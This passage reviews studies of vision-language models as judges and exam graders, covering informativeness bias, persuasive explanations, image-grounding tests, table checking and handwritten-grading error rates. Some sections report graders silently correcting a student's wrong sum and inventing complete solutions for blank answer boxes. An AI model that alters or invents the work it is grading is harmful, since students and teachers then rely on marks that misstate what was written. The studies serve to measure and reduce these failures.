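Anchoring also affects how judges score answers about text that isn't in the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly says that the image doesn't show the name. The other supplies a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer, even though the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that the name can't be determined.

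Zou and colleagues attribute such choices to informativeness bias, a preference for the answer that offers more explanation, facts or examples even when it is wrong. To measure it, they had GPT-4o compare pairs of answers from the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark and pick the more informative one without seeing the image. People had preferred the more informative answer in 68% of pairs and the less informative one in 32%. The bias is a judge's accuracy on the first group of pairs minus its accuracy on the second.

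As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time in the first group and 26.3% in the second, a bias of 59.0 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the bias was 40.6 points. The benchmark's usual score hides this because the first group is larger:

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 = 66.4

With groups of equal size, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%, barely better than chance. Length explains only part of the bias. When Zou and colleagues kept only pairs of similar length, GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points.

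However, the 26.3% doesn't measure how often GPT-4o catches false statements. Zou and colleagues treat the human choice as correct and assume that people who chose the less informative answer did so because it was more accurate. Some of those people may have found the longer answer padded. Isolating the effect of extra text requires answers whose correctness is known and doesn't change.

### Answers that come with an explanation

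In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and added or removed an explanation. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to cause hallucinations, with 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones. Fourteen judges rated each answer from definitely incorrect to definitely correct, without a reference answer.

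| Explanation given with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations increased false acceptances and reduced false penalties. Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to check whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient. Let R_w be the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R_c the share of correct answers that it rejects. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

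d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_c)

c = ½ [z(R_w) + z(R_c)]

A higher d′ means the judge separates wrong answers from correct ones better, and a lower c means it accepts more answers of both kinds. For the average rates without an explanation, z(0.424) is −0.19 and z(0.233) is −0.73, so d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With an ordinary justification, d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The judges became much more lenient, but their ability to tell the answers apart changed little. Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the values for each judge and averaged them.

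The controls suggest that the content of an explanation matters. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Judges accepted even 36% to 39% of the answers they had called definitely incorrect when those answers came with a plausible explanation, compared with 10% when they came with filler.

In many of these cases the judge may not have known the right answer, because the judges answered only 52.1% of the questions correctly on average. Cai and colleagues therefore added 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers. The judges answered 93.2% of these questions correctly themselves. They rejected 84% of the wrong answers that came without an explanation and 77% of those that came with a persuasive one. This 7-point drop is the result closest to response anchoring, and it is about half as large as the drop on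 the harder questions.

The eight open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points when the answers came with explanations. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models. It rose slightly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it also rose for GPT-5.6 Luna on the main set, but not on a second set of images.

The chart questions are the most relevant to misread text because charts contain printed numbers and labels. Ordinary justifications lowered the judges' rejection rate for wrong chart answers by 8.2 points, and persuasive ones lowered it by 11.1. These averages do not show how many explanations misquoted text. An explanation that does so is specific to the question and supports the answer, and these features made judges lenient here.

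### Checking the answers before scoring them

Judges that can answer a question correctly but don't use that answer when grading might do better if they had to write it down first. Zou and colleagues had the judge answer the question itself and then compare both candidate answers with its own. It became better at rejecting informative but wrong answers, but it also rejected correct details that its own answer omitted.

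In their alternative, BIRCH, the judge first checks each candidate against the image and corrects it. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model can't be confirmed. It then merges the corrected candidates into one text that keeps the valid details from both. Finally, it compares the original candidates with the merged text. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

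| Method | All pairs | People preferred the more informative answer | People preferred the less informative answer | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% | 48.9 |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% | 44.8 |

BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight models and two benchmarks. It needs one more call to the model, which increased the time per comparison from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds in the one case that Zou and colleagues timed. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o disagreed with people in more than half of the pairs where they had preferred the less informative answer. Zou and colleagues note that informative but false claims can survive the correction step, and that a judge may prefer the wrong answer even when the merged text is accurate.

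BIRCH can help a judge that reads correctly but doesn't apply what it reads. It doesn't protect against transcription errors, because the same model makes the corrections. A judge that misreads 18.40 as 13.40 would change an accurate answer to 13.40, and the merged text would contain the misreading.

Prompts gave less consistent results. Cai and colleagues told judges to decide conservatively or to answer the question before judging. On average, these instructions raised the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 25% and 13%, respectively, relative to the rate with persuasive explanations alone. But the conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1.0, so its effect on another judge is hard to predict without testing.

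### Judging without the right image

Another test of whether a judge uses the image is to remove it. Zou and colleagues did this and found that accuracy barely changed. On pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4o agreed with people 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six models and two benchmarks, the largest drop was 4.0 points.

In most pairs, people preferred the more informative answer, which a judge can identify from the text alone. The image can therefore add little on a benchmark of this kind, so this result does not show that the judges ignored it. Changes in the score of a single answer are better evidence of whether a judge uses the image.

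Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, measured these changes for 26 judges with 1,804 samples drawn from 29 benchmarks. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10 and scored it again after a change to the image or the question. If the change removes the basis for the answer, the score should fall. Where y is the first score and ŷ the second, the measure for one answer is

max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

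The reported value is the average over all answers with a first score above 1. For an answer first scored 9, the measure is 0 if the score stays at 9 after a black image replaces the original, 0.5 if it falls to 5, and 1 if it falls to 1.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
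| o3 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.99 |

All five judges noticed when the question didn't match the answer, which only requires comparing two texts. They differed widely when the image didn't match. GPT-5.1 deducted only about a fifth of the available points when the image was a black rectangle. It may have treated the image as one that had failed to load and graded only the text, but that can't explain why it also didn't penalize most answers paired with an unrelated picture. Newer models have replaced all five judges, and the large differences within one generation make it risky to assume that their successors behave alike.

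Lee, Park and Im also tested changes that should leave the score alone. In one of them, they printed the question or its keywords on the image. The measure of stability is

1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

so 1 means that the score never moved. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.93 and GPT-5.1 averaged 0.91. These values look equally good, but a judge that ignores the image would get a perfect 1. GPT-5.1's stability is therefore weak evidence that it handles printed text well.

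### When a judge misses the edit

Editing the image so that a false statement becomes true is a finer test than using a black image. Suppose a receipt shows a total of 18.40 and an answer gives it as 13.40. The judge should reject the answer when shown the original receipt and accept it when the 8 has been changed to a 3. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, argue that an unchanged verdict doesn't prove the judge ignores the image, because it may have read the original receipt correctly and missed the edit.

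They call the result of this test the verdict grounding score:

VGS = C − N

C is the share of verdicts that change after the edit, and N is the share that change when the image file is re-encoded with its content intact. Subtracting N from C removes changes unrelated to what the image shows, so a judge that ignores the image scores 0.

Their second measurement uses only the original image. The judge scores a true text and the same text with one visual error, and the detection rate, D, is how often it gives the true text the higher score. Let p₁ be the share of original images in which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and p₂ the same share for edited images. Under their assumptions D equals p₁ and C equals p₂, so

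p₁ − p₂ = D − VGS − N

The left side shows how much worse the judge reads the edited images. On average over four datasets, GPT-4o had a detection rate of 0.65 and a grounding score of 0.43, a gap of 0.22. Subtracting N, which was about 0.09, leaves 0.13, so missed edits account for more than half of the gap.

Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on each of four datasets. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the detection rate was at least as high as the grounding score. On the two larger datasets, one of charts and one of visual illusions and similar traps, the typical judge acted on only 54% of the edits to details that it could otherwise read. In six combinations, rejecting every judge with a grounding score below 0.20 would have excluded one that found more than half of the errors in the original images.

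In the clearest of these six cases, Llama-3.2-Vision detected every error in 22 science questions but had a grounding score of 0. The case is weaker than it looks, because a follow-up measurement showed that the model's scores did move after the edits, but not far enough to cross the line between pass and fail. The low grounding score was still a false alarm, but the threshold caused it, not a missed edit.

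The objection changes how to read tests that alter the image. Khanbayov and Kurban add that reacting to a missing image is different from using its content. The four commercial judges they tested changed 77% of verdicts when the image was blank and 57% when it was wrong. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Claude Opus 4.5 reacted more strongly to the wrong image than to a black one. The two studies used different models and measures, but a blank image is a poor test of whether a judge uses the image's content.

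The objection is weak against Park and colleagues, who changed the answer but not the image. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend using this type of test alongside the grounding score. Their derivation also assumes that what a judge reads depends only on the image. Response anchoring violates this assumption, because an anchored judge's reading changes with the answer it is grading.

A detection rate above one half does not make a judge good, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.50, and even Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of the nine at 0.87, missed about one error in eight. Khanbayov and Kurban also tested a tenth model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on charts, where it had a grounding score of 0.04 and a detection rate of 0.21. Both measures were low, so the auditor's suspicion would have been justified for this model.

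### Scores that move for no reason

Correcting for harmless changes also matters in tests that alter the answer. When Khan and colleagues planted errors in good answers, they counted an error as undetected if the score stayed the same. They also made 473 harmless edits, such as paraphrases, which should not have affected the score.

With a prompt that asks for separate scores on aspects such as accuracy and clarity, GPT-5.4's scores stayed the same after 28.2% of real errors and 28.4% of harmless edits. Claude Opus 4.6's stayed the same after 24.6% and 26.3%. With a simpler prompt, GPT-5.4's stayed the same after 44.1% and 47.8%. In each case, the scores changed almost as often after harmless edits as after real errors. Khan and colleagues recommend the prompt with separate scores because it leaves fewer errors undetected, but much of the apparent detection may be ordinary variation in scoring.

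Some of the planted errors concern text. In one, the answer says a sign reads "GO" when it reads "STOP". Others change a number or reverse the trend in a chart. Khan and colleagues group these with errors of logic and cause, so they report no separate rate for misquoted text. Judges scoring one answer at a time found this group easier than errors about objects, attributes and positions.

They also had a second model search their Gemini judge's written justifications for errors that the scores did not reflect. This found only slightly more errors than were detected from the scores alone, so in most of the missed cases the justification contains no sign that the judge noticed anything.

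### Judges that check spelling and tables

In all these tests, text is at most one part of the material. Text is the main thing to judge when an image generator has to draw a sign or software converts a printed table into a file.

Khan and colleagues cover the first case with 332 damaged pictures. Some have wrong lettering, such as a shop sign that reads "COEFEE" instead of "COFFEE", and others have a word cut short, such as "STO" for "STOP". The rest have misplaced signs or wrong symbols. Judges found these errors particularly hard to detect when they had the correct picture as a reference, which should have made the task easier. Repair could explain this, since a judge that reads "COEFEE" as "COFFEE" sees two identical signs. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, because the judges did not have to transcribe the signs.

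The second case shows repair. In *The false positive problem* (2026), Billa, Hu and Agarwal describe an experiment by their employer, Reducto, which sells document-reading software. Reducto has an interest in the result, because judges that report false errors lower the scores of products like its own. But it has released the data and prompts, so others can repeat the test.

Reducto's design avoids human labelling. Reducto converted images of tables from public documents to HTML, the code used for web pages, and rendered that code as new images. Each new image therefore matches its code, even if the first conversion contained mistakes. This gave 538 clean pairs of image and code. Reducto then made 538 corrupted pairs, each with one planted error, such as a misspelled cell or a missing column. Seven judges checked the content, structure and formatting of every pair. Any error a judge reports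 in a clean pair is a false penalty.

One rendered table and its code both contain the misspelled labels "Pre-Primany" and "Primany". Five of the seven judges (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4) claimed that the labels in the image were "Pre-Primary" and "Primary", and rejected the pair even though the code matched the image.

This is the reverse of response anchoring. The judges wrote the spelling they expected, as a human proofreader might, even though the misspelling appeared in both the image and the code. The example shows that repair can change a verdict in current models, but not how often this happens, because Billa and colleagues do not count how many of the false penalties came from corrected spelling.

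The comparison of models shows why one error rate isn't enough to choose a judge. GPT-5.6 Sol reported errors in clean tables more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Luna reported relatively few errors, but it also often missed the planted ones. In one corrupted table, the code made nearly all the text bold and italic, and Luna described the formatting as faithful.

Billa and colleagues recommend giving the judge a reference output and asking about content, structure and formatting in separate calls. They report, without giving a figure, that this significantly lowers the rate of false penalties in their own work. Separate calls may reduce confusion between the three tasks, but they would not stop a judge from reading "Primany" as "Primary", since it still has to read that word in the call about content.

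## Studies of handwritten exam grading: how often misreadings change marks

Most of the experiments described so far measure a judge's reading or its verdicts, but not how the reading affects the verdicts. Researchers can study this link in exam grading by comparing a model's transcript with the student's page and its marks with a teacher's.

### Circuit homework with verified transcripts

Sun and colleagues made this connection for an undergraduate circuit analysis course at a large US public university. Their dataset, EDU-CIRCUIT-HW, contains 1,334 handwritten solutions by 29 students to 62 textbook problems, all marked by experts. Experts also prepared reference transcripts for 513 of the solutions, describing in words any circuit or graph the student drew.

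Six models transcribed these 513 solutions. GPT-5.1 then graded each transcript without seeing the page, using a reference solution and a rubric for that problem. The rubric sets separate deductions for wrong equations, flawed methods, missing or incorrect units, calculation errors and incomplete work. GPT-5.1 also graded the reference transcripts, which shows how well it marks when the transcription is correct.

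Sun and colleagues measured reading by the share of transcripts with at least one error and the average number of errors per solution. They counted an item, such as an equation or a sentence, as an error if its meaning differed from the reference, so stray symbols that didn't change the meaning didn't count. They measured grading by how often GPT-5.1 agreed with the expert on three increasingly strict questions: whether the solution contains any mistake, which kinds it contains, and how many points to deduct for each. If the expert deducts 0.1 points for an equation and 0.2 for the method, and GPT-5.1 deducts 0.1 and 0.3, they agree on the first two questions but not the third.

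| Result, by source of the transcript | Reference transcript | Gemini-3-Preview | GPT-5.1 | Claude-4.5-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with an error | – | 37.62% | 71.54% | 80.70% |
| Errors per solution | – | 0.61 | 2.05 | 2.76 |
| Agreement on any mistake | 89.47% | 87.91% | 77.78% | 77.58% |
| Agreement on kinds | 78.36% | 78.17% | 65.50% | 63.16% |
| Agreement on points | 74.46% | 74.27% | 61.99% | 59.84% |
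| Error impact rate | – | 7.60% | 17.89% | 18.05% |

GPT-5.1 agreed with the expert on points almost as often when grading from Gemini's transcripts as when grading from the reference transcripts. The difference was one solution out of 513, or 0.19 percentage points. With Claude's transcripts, the difference was 75 solutions.

Even with correct transcripts, GPT-5.1 agreed with the expert on points for about three quarters of the solutions, while a graduate student who marked directly from the pages agreed 81.3% of the time. Better reading alone would therefore not bring GPT-5.1 up to the level of a human assistant. Some of the disagreement may come from the experts, since Sun and colleagues acknowledge that marking such work is partly subjective.

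The three models in the table date from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with newer ones, which probably make fewer errors. The comparison may also favour Gemini slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference transcripts, which the experts then corrected, and it also compared each model's transcript with the reference. If the experts overlooked an error in a draft, a model that read the page correctly would appear wrong. Any such bias probably doesn't explain the ranking, because the two Gemini models also led on agreement with the experts' marks, a measure that doesn't depend on the reference transcripts.

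### Why most misreadings leave the mark alone

Gemini made at least one error in 37.62% of its transcripts, but only 7.60% of its individual errors led to a grading error. It averaged 0.61 errors per transcript across 513 solutions, which gives about 313 errors, spread over 193 transcripts. About 24 of those errors led to a grading error, so misreadings affected the grading of at most about 24 solutions, or less than 5%.

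Most transcription errors don't change the mark because the rubric checks only part of what the student wrote. Under a stricter rubric, more of them do. Agreement on whether there is any mistake was 12.9 points lower with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, the worst of the six transcribers, than with Gemini, the best. Agreement on the exact deductions was 17.4 points lower.

The error impact rate also differs between models. Multiplying the number of errors per solution by that rate gives about 5 harmful errors per 100 solutions for Gemini, 37 for GPT-5.1 and 50 for Claude. Claude made 4.5 times as many errors as Gemini but nearly 11 times as many harmful ones. Sun and colleagues suggest that models that transcribe more accurately capture more of the content that matters in context.

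Gemini's 24 harmful errors are hard to reconcile with a net loss of only one solution on points. Some of the errors may have been in solutions that GPT-5.1 would have marked differently from the expert anyway, and others may have cancelled out a marking error. Each model also ran only once, so chance variation in GPT-5.1's grading could hide a small effect. The comparison with the baseline measures the net effect on marks, which can be much smaller than the number of marks that misreadings change.

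Sun and colleagues report that the misreadings mainly caused false penalties, so their regrading step rechecks only solutions that lost points. One would expect this pattern when about 72% of the solutions are correct, because almost any change to a correct solution makes it wrong.

### Symbols and diagrams

Sun and colleagues divide the transcription errors into four categories.

| Category | What the model gets wrong | Example |
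|---|---|---|
| Symbols and characters | A digit, sign, operator or unit | −15 becomes −5 |
| Structure and notation | The layout of a formula, or a variable's name | (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/16) becomes 8 / (8 + 16) |
| Diagrams | The connections or labels in a drawing | A current runs through the wrong resistor |
| Text and logic | The wording or order of the argument | "t < 0" becomes "t > 0", or a step disappears |

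Symbol errors were the most common, and about 20% of them affected the grade. For errors in diagrams and in text and logic, the rate was often below 10%. Much of this difference is due to the rubric, under which wrong equations, units and arithmetic lose points, so a lost minus sign changes something the grader checks. A circuit drawing usually supports the equations, and the grader can often mark those without it.

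By contrast, *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reviews six studies of handwritten grading and concludes that having to interpret diagrams makes grading less reliable. The two findings are compatible if the exams award marks for different things. When a question asks for a sketch, the drawing is the answer, and misreading it is as serious as misreading a final number. The low rate for diagrams in the circuit course therefore shouldn't reassure anyone who grades geometry or graph sketching. Sun and colleagues also warn that the same errors would be catastrophic for software that builds a circuit from the transcript.

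### A student's sum, corrected

Sun and colleagues' categories describe what changed in the transcript but don't separate random slips from repairs. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* documents a repair in calculus quizzes taken by nearly 800 students at the University of California, Irvine. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from April 2025, transcribed the answers and graded most of them.

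In one quiz, a student working out a limit wrote 3 + 2 = 6. The researchers had the model transcribe the page three times. Two transcripts kept the mistake, but the third changed it to 3 + 2 = 5. A grader given only the third transcript would have no arithmetic error to penalise.

The researchers then added the instruction "Do not correct any math or logical errors or typos", and the model did not correct the sum in repeated runs. This is weak evidence that the instruction works, because the model had corrected the sum in only one of three attempts without it. If that were its true rate, five runs in a row would still contain no correction about 13% of the time. Across the study, the researchers reported such corrections in less than 2% of samples even with the instruction. In one of them, a student wrote the second term of a series as 2^(4−1)/3^(4−1), and the model changed the lower exponent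 to 4+3, as the formula in the question requires. As in the equation experiments, the instruction seems to reduce corrections without eliminating them.

This use of context also helps students. On another page, the model added parentheses that the student had left out and recognised a faint minus sign. Mathpix, a commercial program for reading formulas, made several errors on that page, and the solution lost a point. On a set of 171 difficult solutions, the researchers rated 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's transcripts as acceptable, compared with 55% of Mathpix's. A teacher would probably welcome the added parentheses but not the corrected sum, and the instruction not to correct errors doesn't distinguish between the two.

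Reviewers also checked 3,851 answers across the course and rated 87.6% of the transcripts as acceptable, meaning exact or good enough to grade. Not all of the other 12.4% received wrong marks, and the study doesn't report how many did. The model scored answers 0.40 points lower than teaching assistants did on average. Where it scored an answer at least a point lower, the researchers attribute most of the gaps to misreadings or lenient assistants, without separating the two.

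Most of the 27 unacceptable transcripts in the difficult set had layout problems. When students squeezed one fraction inside another, the model failed to identify which terms belonged above or below the main line. The system also reads the final-answer box separately from the working, so the model has little context for deciphering a badly written word or number there. A correct answer can therefore look wrong even when the model has read the derivation perfectly. In one case, the model transcribed "Divergent" as "Dirugnt". The grader interpreted that misspelling correctly, but a misread digit would be much harder to recover. The researchers instructed the grader to overlook small discrepancies in the box when the working clearly supports the right value.

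When a student left a box blank or nearly blank, the model sometimes invented a complete solution. Printing "Solution" and "Final Answer" inside the boxes and using a prompt that asked only for the text in the image suppressed this.

### Blurred photographs, rotated pages and crossed-out work

Photographs add problems that even a careful writer can't prevent. Levine and colleagues tested three models on 600 photographed answers from two university courses. In the numerical methods course, students worked in groups and photographed their work with phones or laptops. In the dynamics course, students used document cameras during supervised exams. The researchers compared each model's decision on every rubric item with the instructor's. When the two disagreed, they read the model's output to find out why.

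They attribute 87% of the errors made by the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, to misreading. This appears to be the unweighted average of five questions, two of which had very few errors. Weighting each question by its number of disagreements gives about 75%. By the same figures, misreadings caused a wrong decision on about 4% of all rubric items. The share was about 1.5% in the numerical methods course and 7% in the dynamics exams, so standard cameras did not guarantee better readings, although the questions also differed.

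Misreadings account for much more of the grading error here than in the circuit course, where GPT-5.1 often disagreed with the expert even when the transcript was correct. This is partly because Levine and colleagues' models decided whether each of five to nine rubric items applied, while GPT-5.1 had to find every mistake in a solution and match the exact deduction.

Blur was a common cause of misreading. Some students had photographed a tablet screen, and some document camera pictures were out of focus or showed motion blur. Models left out or mistranscribed parts of these answers. Some images were unclear even to the course staff, who could often infer what a half-legible line said, though with some risk of error.

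Rotated pages, which students could have turned with a tool on the upload page, also made the models less accurate. The models invented text most often when images were blurred or rotated, and this text sometimes resembled the reference solution, which raised the student's mark. In the rotated answer described earlier, the model ticked a rubric item for bad photographs but still declared all the computations correct. A grading system could send pages with that tick to a person.

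Levine and colleagues identified these causes by inspecting the errors afterwards. They did not count how many errors each cause produced or photograph the same answer under different conditions. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (Lucy, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a controlled test. It used schoolchildren's handwritten and hand-drawn mathematics, with questions and answers based on teachers' descriptions of the work. One researcher redrew 336 of the images neatly with a digital pen, keeping the content and its position. Four models from 2025 generally described the clean versions more accurately, so image quality does matter.

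Even on the redrawn images, all four models described incorrect work less accurately than correct work, by 4 to 10 percentage points, compared with 6 to 10 on the originals. Lucy and colleagues found that 29% to 35% of the wrong descriptions of incorrect work matched what most students with correct answers had written. For example, a model might report that a student drew 9 squares, as the correct solution requires, when the student drew 12. These matches are consistent with repair, but Lucy and colleagues did not estimate how many would occur by chance, whereas Kawakatsu and Ishiyama did for equations. A sharper camera would help with blur, but the models would probably still read incorrect work less accurately.

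Crossed-out work causes transcription errors even in a perfect scan. In the calculus study, the model sometimes transcribed deleted lines or dropped valid symbols next to them, and prompting it to ignore deletions often made it omit valid work as well. For *HANS*, Wu, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 5,213 images of answers from eighth-grade mathematics exams in China and marked the regions that students had erased, crossed out or written over. Three-quarters of their training images contain such regions. They used the markings to train a transcription model that gives less weight to deleted ink, but they did not test the effect on grades.

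### Single letters in set fields

One way to avoid these problems is to give the model less to read. *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (Grabowski, 2026) describes exams in which students solve problems on paper and then enter each result as a capital letter in a printed table. The model reads only the table. Grabowski tested this on 61 anonymised exams from Offenburg University in Germany, with 3,141 letters in total.

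The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read 98.4% of the letters correctly when the prompt listed the expected answers and 97.6% when it didn't. Results were similar in *Hybrid E-Assessment in Higher Education*, where Gemini 3 Flash misread 35 of 3,009 letters and GPT-5 misread 104.

Grabowski's comparison of the two prompts shows what happens when a model knows the right answer before it reads the page.

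| Model | False penalties, answers hidden | False penalties, answers shown | False acceptances, answers hidden | False acceptances, answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52 | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 12 | 1 | 16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 144 | 27 | 5 | 80 |
| Grok-4.3 | 239 | 39 | 1 | 193 |

Showing the expected answers reduced false penalties in every model but increased false acceptances. This trade-off was worthwhile for the Gemini models, but Grok-4.3 accepted 193 wrong answers, about a quarter of all the wrong answers in the exams.

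This may explain why the longer exams produced errors in opposite directions. In the circuit course, where misreadings mostly lowered students' marks, the grader received the reference solution. Levine and colleagues' models could have access to a reference solution while reading the photograph, and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly ticked about 2.5 times as many rubric items as it wrongly left blank. The two studies differ in other ways, but the letter test isolates the effect of the answer key.

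It also shows that misreading a short answer is more likely to change a mark than misreading part of a derivation. At 98.4% accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite misread about 51 letters, and 25 of these misreadings changed a mark. That is an error impact rate of roughly one half, compared with 7.60% for Gemini's errors in the circuit course. A derivation contains many symbols that the rubric doesn't check, and it often repeats a result that the model misread elsewhere. A single-letter answer has neither, so misreading a correct letter always loses the student the mark. Set fields make misreadings rarer, but each one is more likely to change a mark, and students get no partial credit for their working.

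Grabowski converted the points into grades on an example scale to see how much the errors affected final results. With the expected answers shown, 54 of the 61 exams kept the same grade, four received a better one and three a worse one. Each of the three fell by one step, for example from 2.0 to 2.3 on the German scale, where lower numbers are better. Without the expected answers, 12 exams received a worse grade and none a better one.

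No students reviewed their marked exams in this study, although the paper's abstract describes the three worse grades as "all caught by a student self-review step". In the proposed system, each student would receive the marked exam by email and could complain if the grade was too low. Grabowski assumes that the three affected students would do so.

Experience with human graders makes the assumption plausible. On the Belgian entrance exam that Schaus and Ronval studied, human graders sometimes clicked the wrong box in the marking software. Students who reviewed their papers generally spotted these errors when they had lost marks, but never reported errors in their favour. Self-review would therefore probably not correct the four inflated grades. Grabowski considers those harmless, which is easier to accept for a small improvement than for an undeserved pass. Students can also check a letter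 quickly, but to find a misread sign in a page of algebra, they must compare the judge's rationale with their own work.

### Long derivations with a newer model

Schaus and Ronval published the most recent results for long answers in November 2026. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the entrance exam papers. Its total scores differed from the human scores by an average of 4.7% to 7.1% of the scale, depending on the subject, and it agreed with the human graders on whether a student passed in 85% to 92% of cases. Nearly all the disagreements about passing involved students close to the threshold.

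These figures combine the model's misreadings and marking errors with mistakes by the human graders, and errors in different questions can cancel out in a total. When Schaus and Ronval checked the few papers with the largest disagreements, they found several in which the model was right, such as when a grader had given full marks for a blank answer.

The model also graded the geometry exam four times. Two runs differed by an average of only 0.58 points out of 40. This shows that chance has little effect on the marks, but a model that misreads the same minus sign every time will also produce consistent scores. Repeated runs can reveal only misreadings that vary between runs, such as the sum that GPT-4.1-mini corrected once in three attempts.

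### Whether to transcribe before grading

Separating reading from grading leaves a transcript that a person can check, but it may also change how accurate the grades are. Nath, Bathina and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?*, which introduced FERMAT, the set of school mathematics solutions used in some of the reading experiments. FERMAT contains 2,244 solutions that 43 people copied out by hand and photographed. Most have a planted error, and the other 340 have only harmless changes, such as a renamed variable.

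Nine models looked for the errors in two ways. In the first, a model examined the image directly. In the second, it transcribed the image into LaTeX and then examined only that text. The table shows four of the nine models. Detection scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on solutions with an error and on those without, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Detects an error, from image | Detects an error, from transcript | Locates the error, from image | Locates the error, from transcript |
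|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63% | 67% | 43% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 64% | 45% | 50% |
| Pixtral-124B | 52% | 59% | 24% | 40% |
| Phi-3.5 | 52% | 51% | 6% | 9% |

Transcribing first improved error detection in seven of the nine models and error location in all nine. Nath and colleagues suggest that models like Pixtral benefit from working with text because they read handwriting fairly well but reason poorly about images. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which they consider better at combining text and images, generally gained less. All nine models are from 2024 or earlier, and their detection scores were not far above chance, so the results are weak evidence about whether a current judge needs the extra step.

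More recent evidence is mixed. Levine and colleagues chose a single call because their earlier work had found it more accurate than separate transcription and grading. The model still produces a transcript in that call, but it has access to the photograph while it grades. In FERMAT, the second step did not include the image, so the test measures the benefit of transcribing the text and the drawback of removing the image together.

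Lucy and colleagues partly separated these effects. They had models describe each child's work and then answer questions about its correctness, given both the image and the description. These descriptions improved the answers almost as much as teachers' descriptions did. This favours transcribing first and keeping the image, at least for the four 2025 models they tested. But even with teachers' descriptions, the models judged correctness less accurately than they answered other kinds of questions with no description, so some of the difficulty is in judging correctness.

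A judge that still has the image can check the transcript against it, but may not do so. If the model has already transcribed a line as 3 + 2 = 5, it may grade that transcription instead of what the student wrote. None of these comparisons measures how often a student's mistake lost no marks because the model had corrected it while transcribing.

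## Calculating the effect of misreadings on scores and rankings

A misreading spoils a verdict only if three things happen. The judge misreads some text, the misread part matters to the question, and the change crosses a scoring boundary, such as the line between pass and fail. The chance of all three is a product, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

P(spoiled verdict) = P(misread) × P(matters | misread) × P(crosses | misread and matters)

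Suppose a judge misreads something on 20% of receipts, the misread part matters to the question in 25% of those cases, and the verdict changes in 60% of the cases where it matters. Misreadings then change 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.03, or 3%, of verdicts.

The second factor, the share of misreadings that matter, has to be estimated from actual misreadings. Some misreadings repair the student's work by changing a wrong digit to the right one, and that wrong digit is the one the grader needs to see. Misreadings can therefore matter more often than the share of needed characters suggests, which is 1 in 60 if the grader needs 5 of the 300 characters on a page.

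### Harmful errors and lost agreement

For a single transcription error, the last two factors together are the error impact rate. Multiplying this rate by the number of errors per solution gives the number of harmful errors per solution. For two of the models that transcribed circuit homework for Sun and colleagues, the table compares this number with the agreement lost when GPT-5.1 graded from each model's transcripts instead of the reference transcripts.

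| | Gemini-3-Preview | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per solution | 0.61 | 2.05 |
| Error impact rate | 7.60% | 17.89% |
| Harmful errors per 100 solutions | 4.6 | 36.7 |
| Agreement lost on any mistake | 1.56 points | 11.69 points |
| Agreement lost on kinds | 0.19 points | 12.86 points |
| Agreement lost on points | 0.19 points | 12.47 points |

The products are much larger than the losses. Miscounted errors can't explain the difference, because in a check of 186 transcripts, the model that counted them reported 322 errors and experts found 326.

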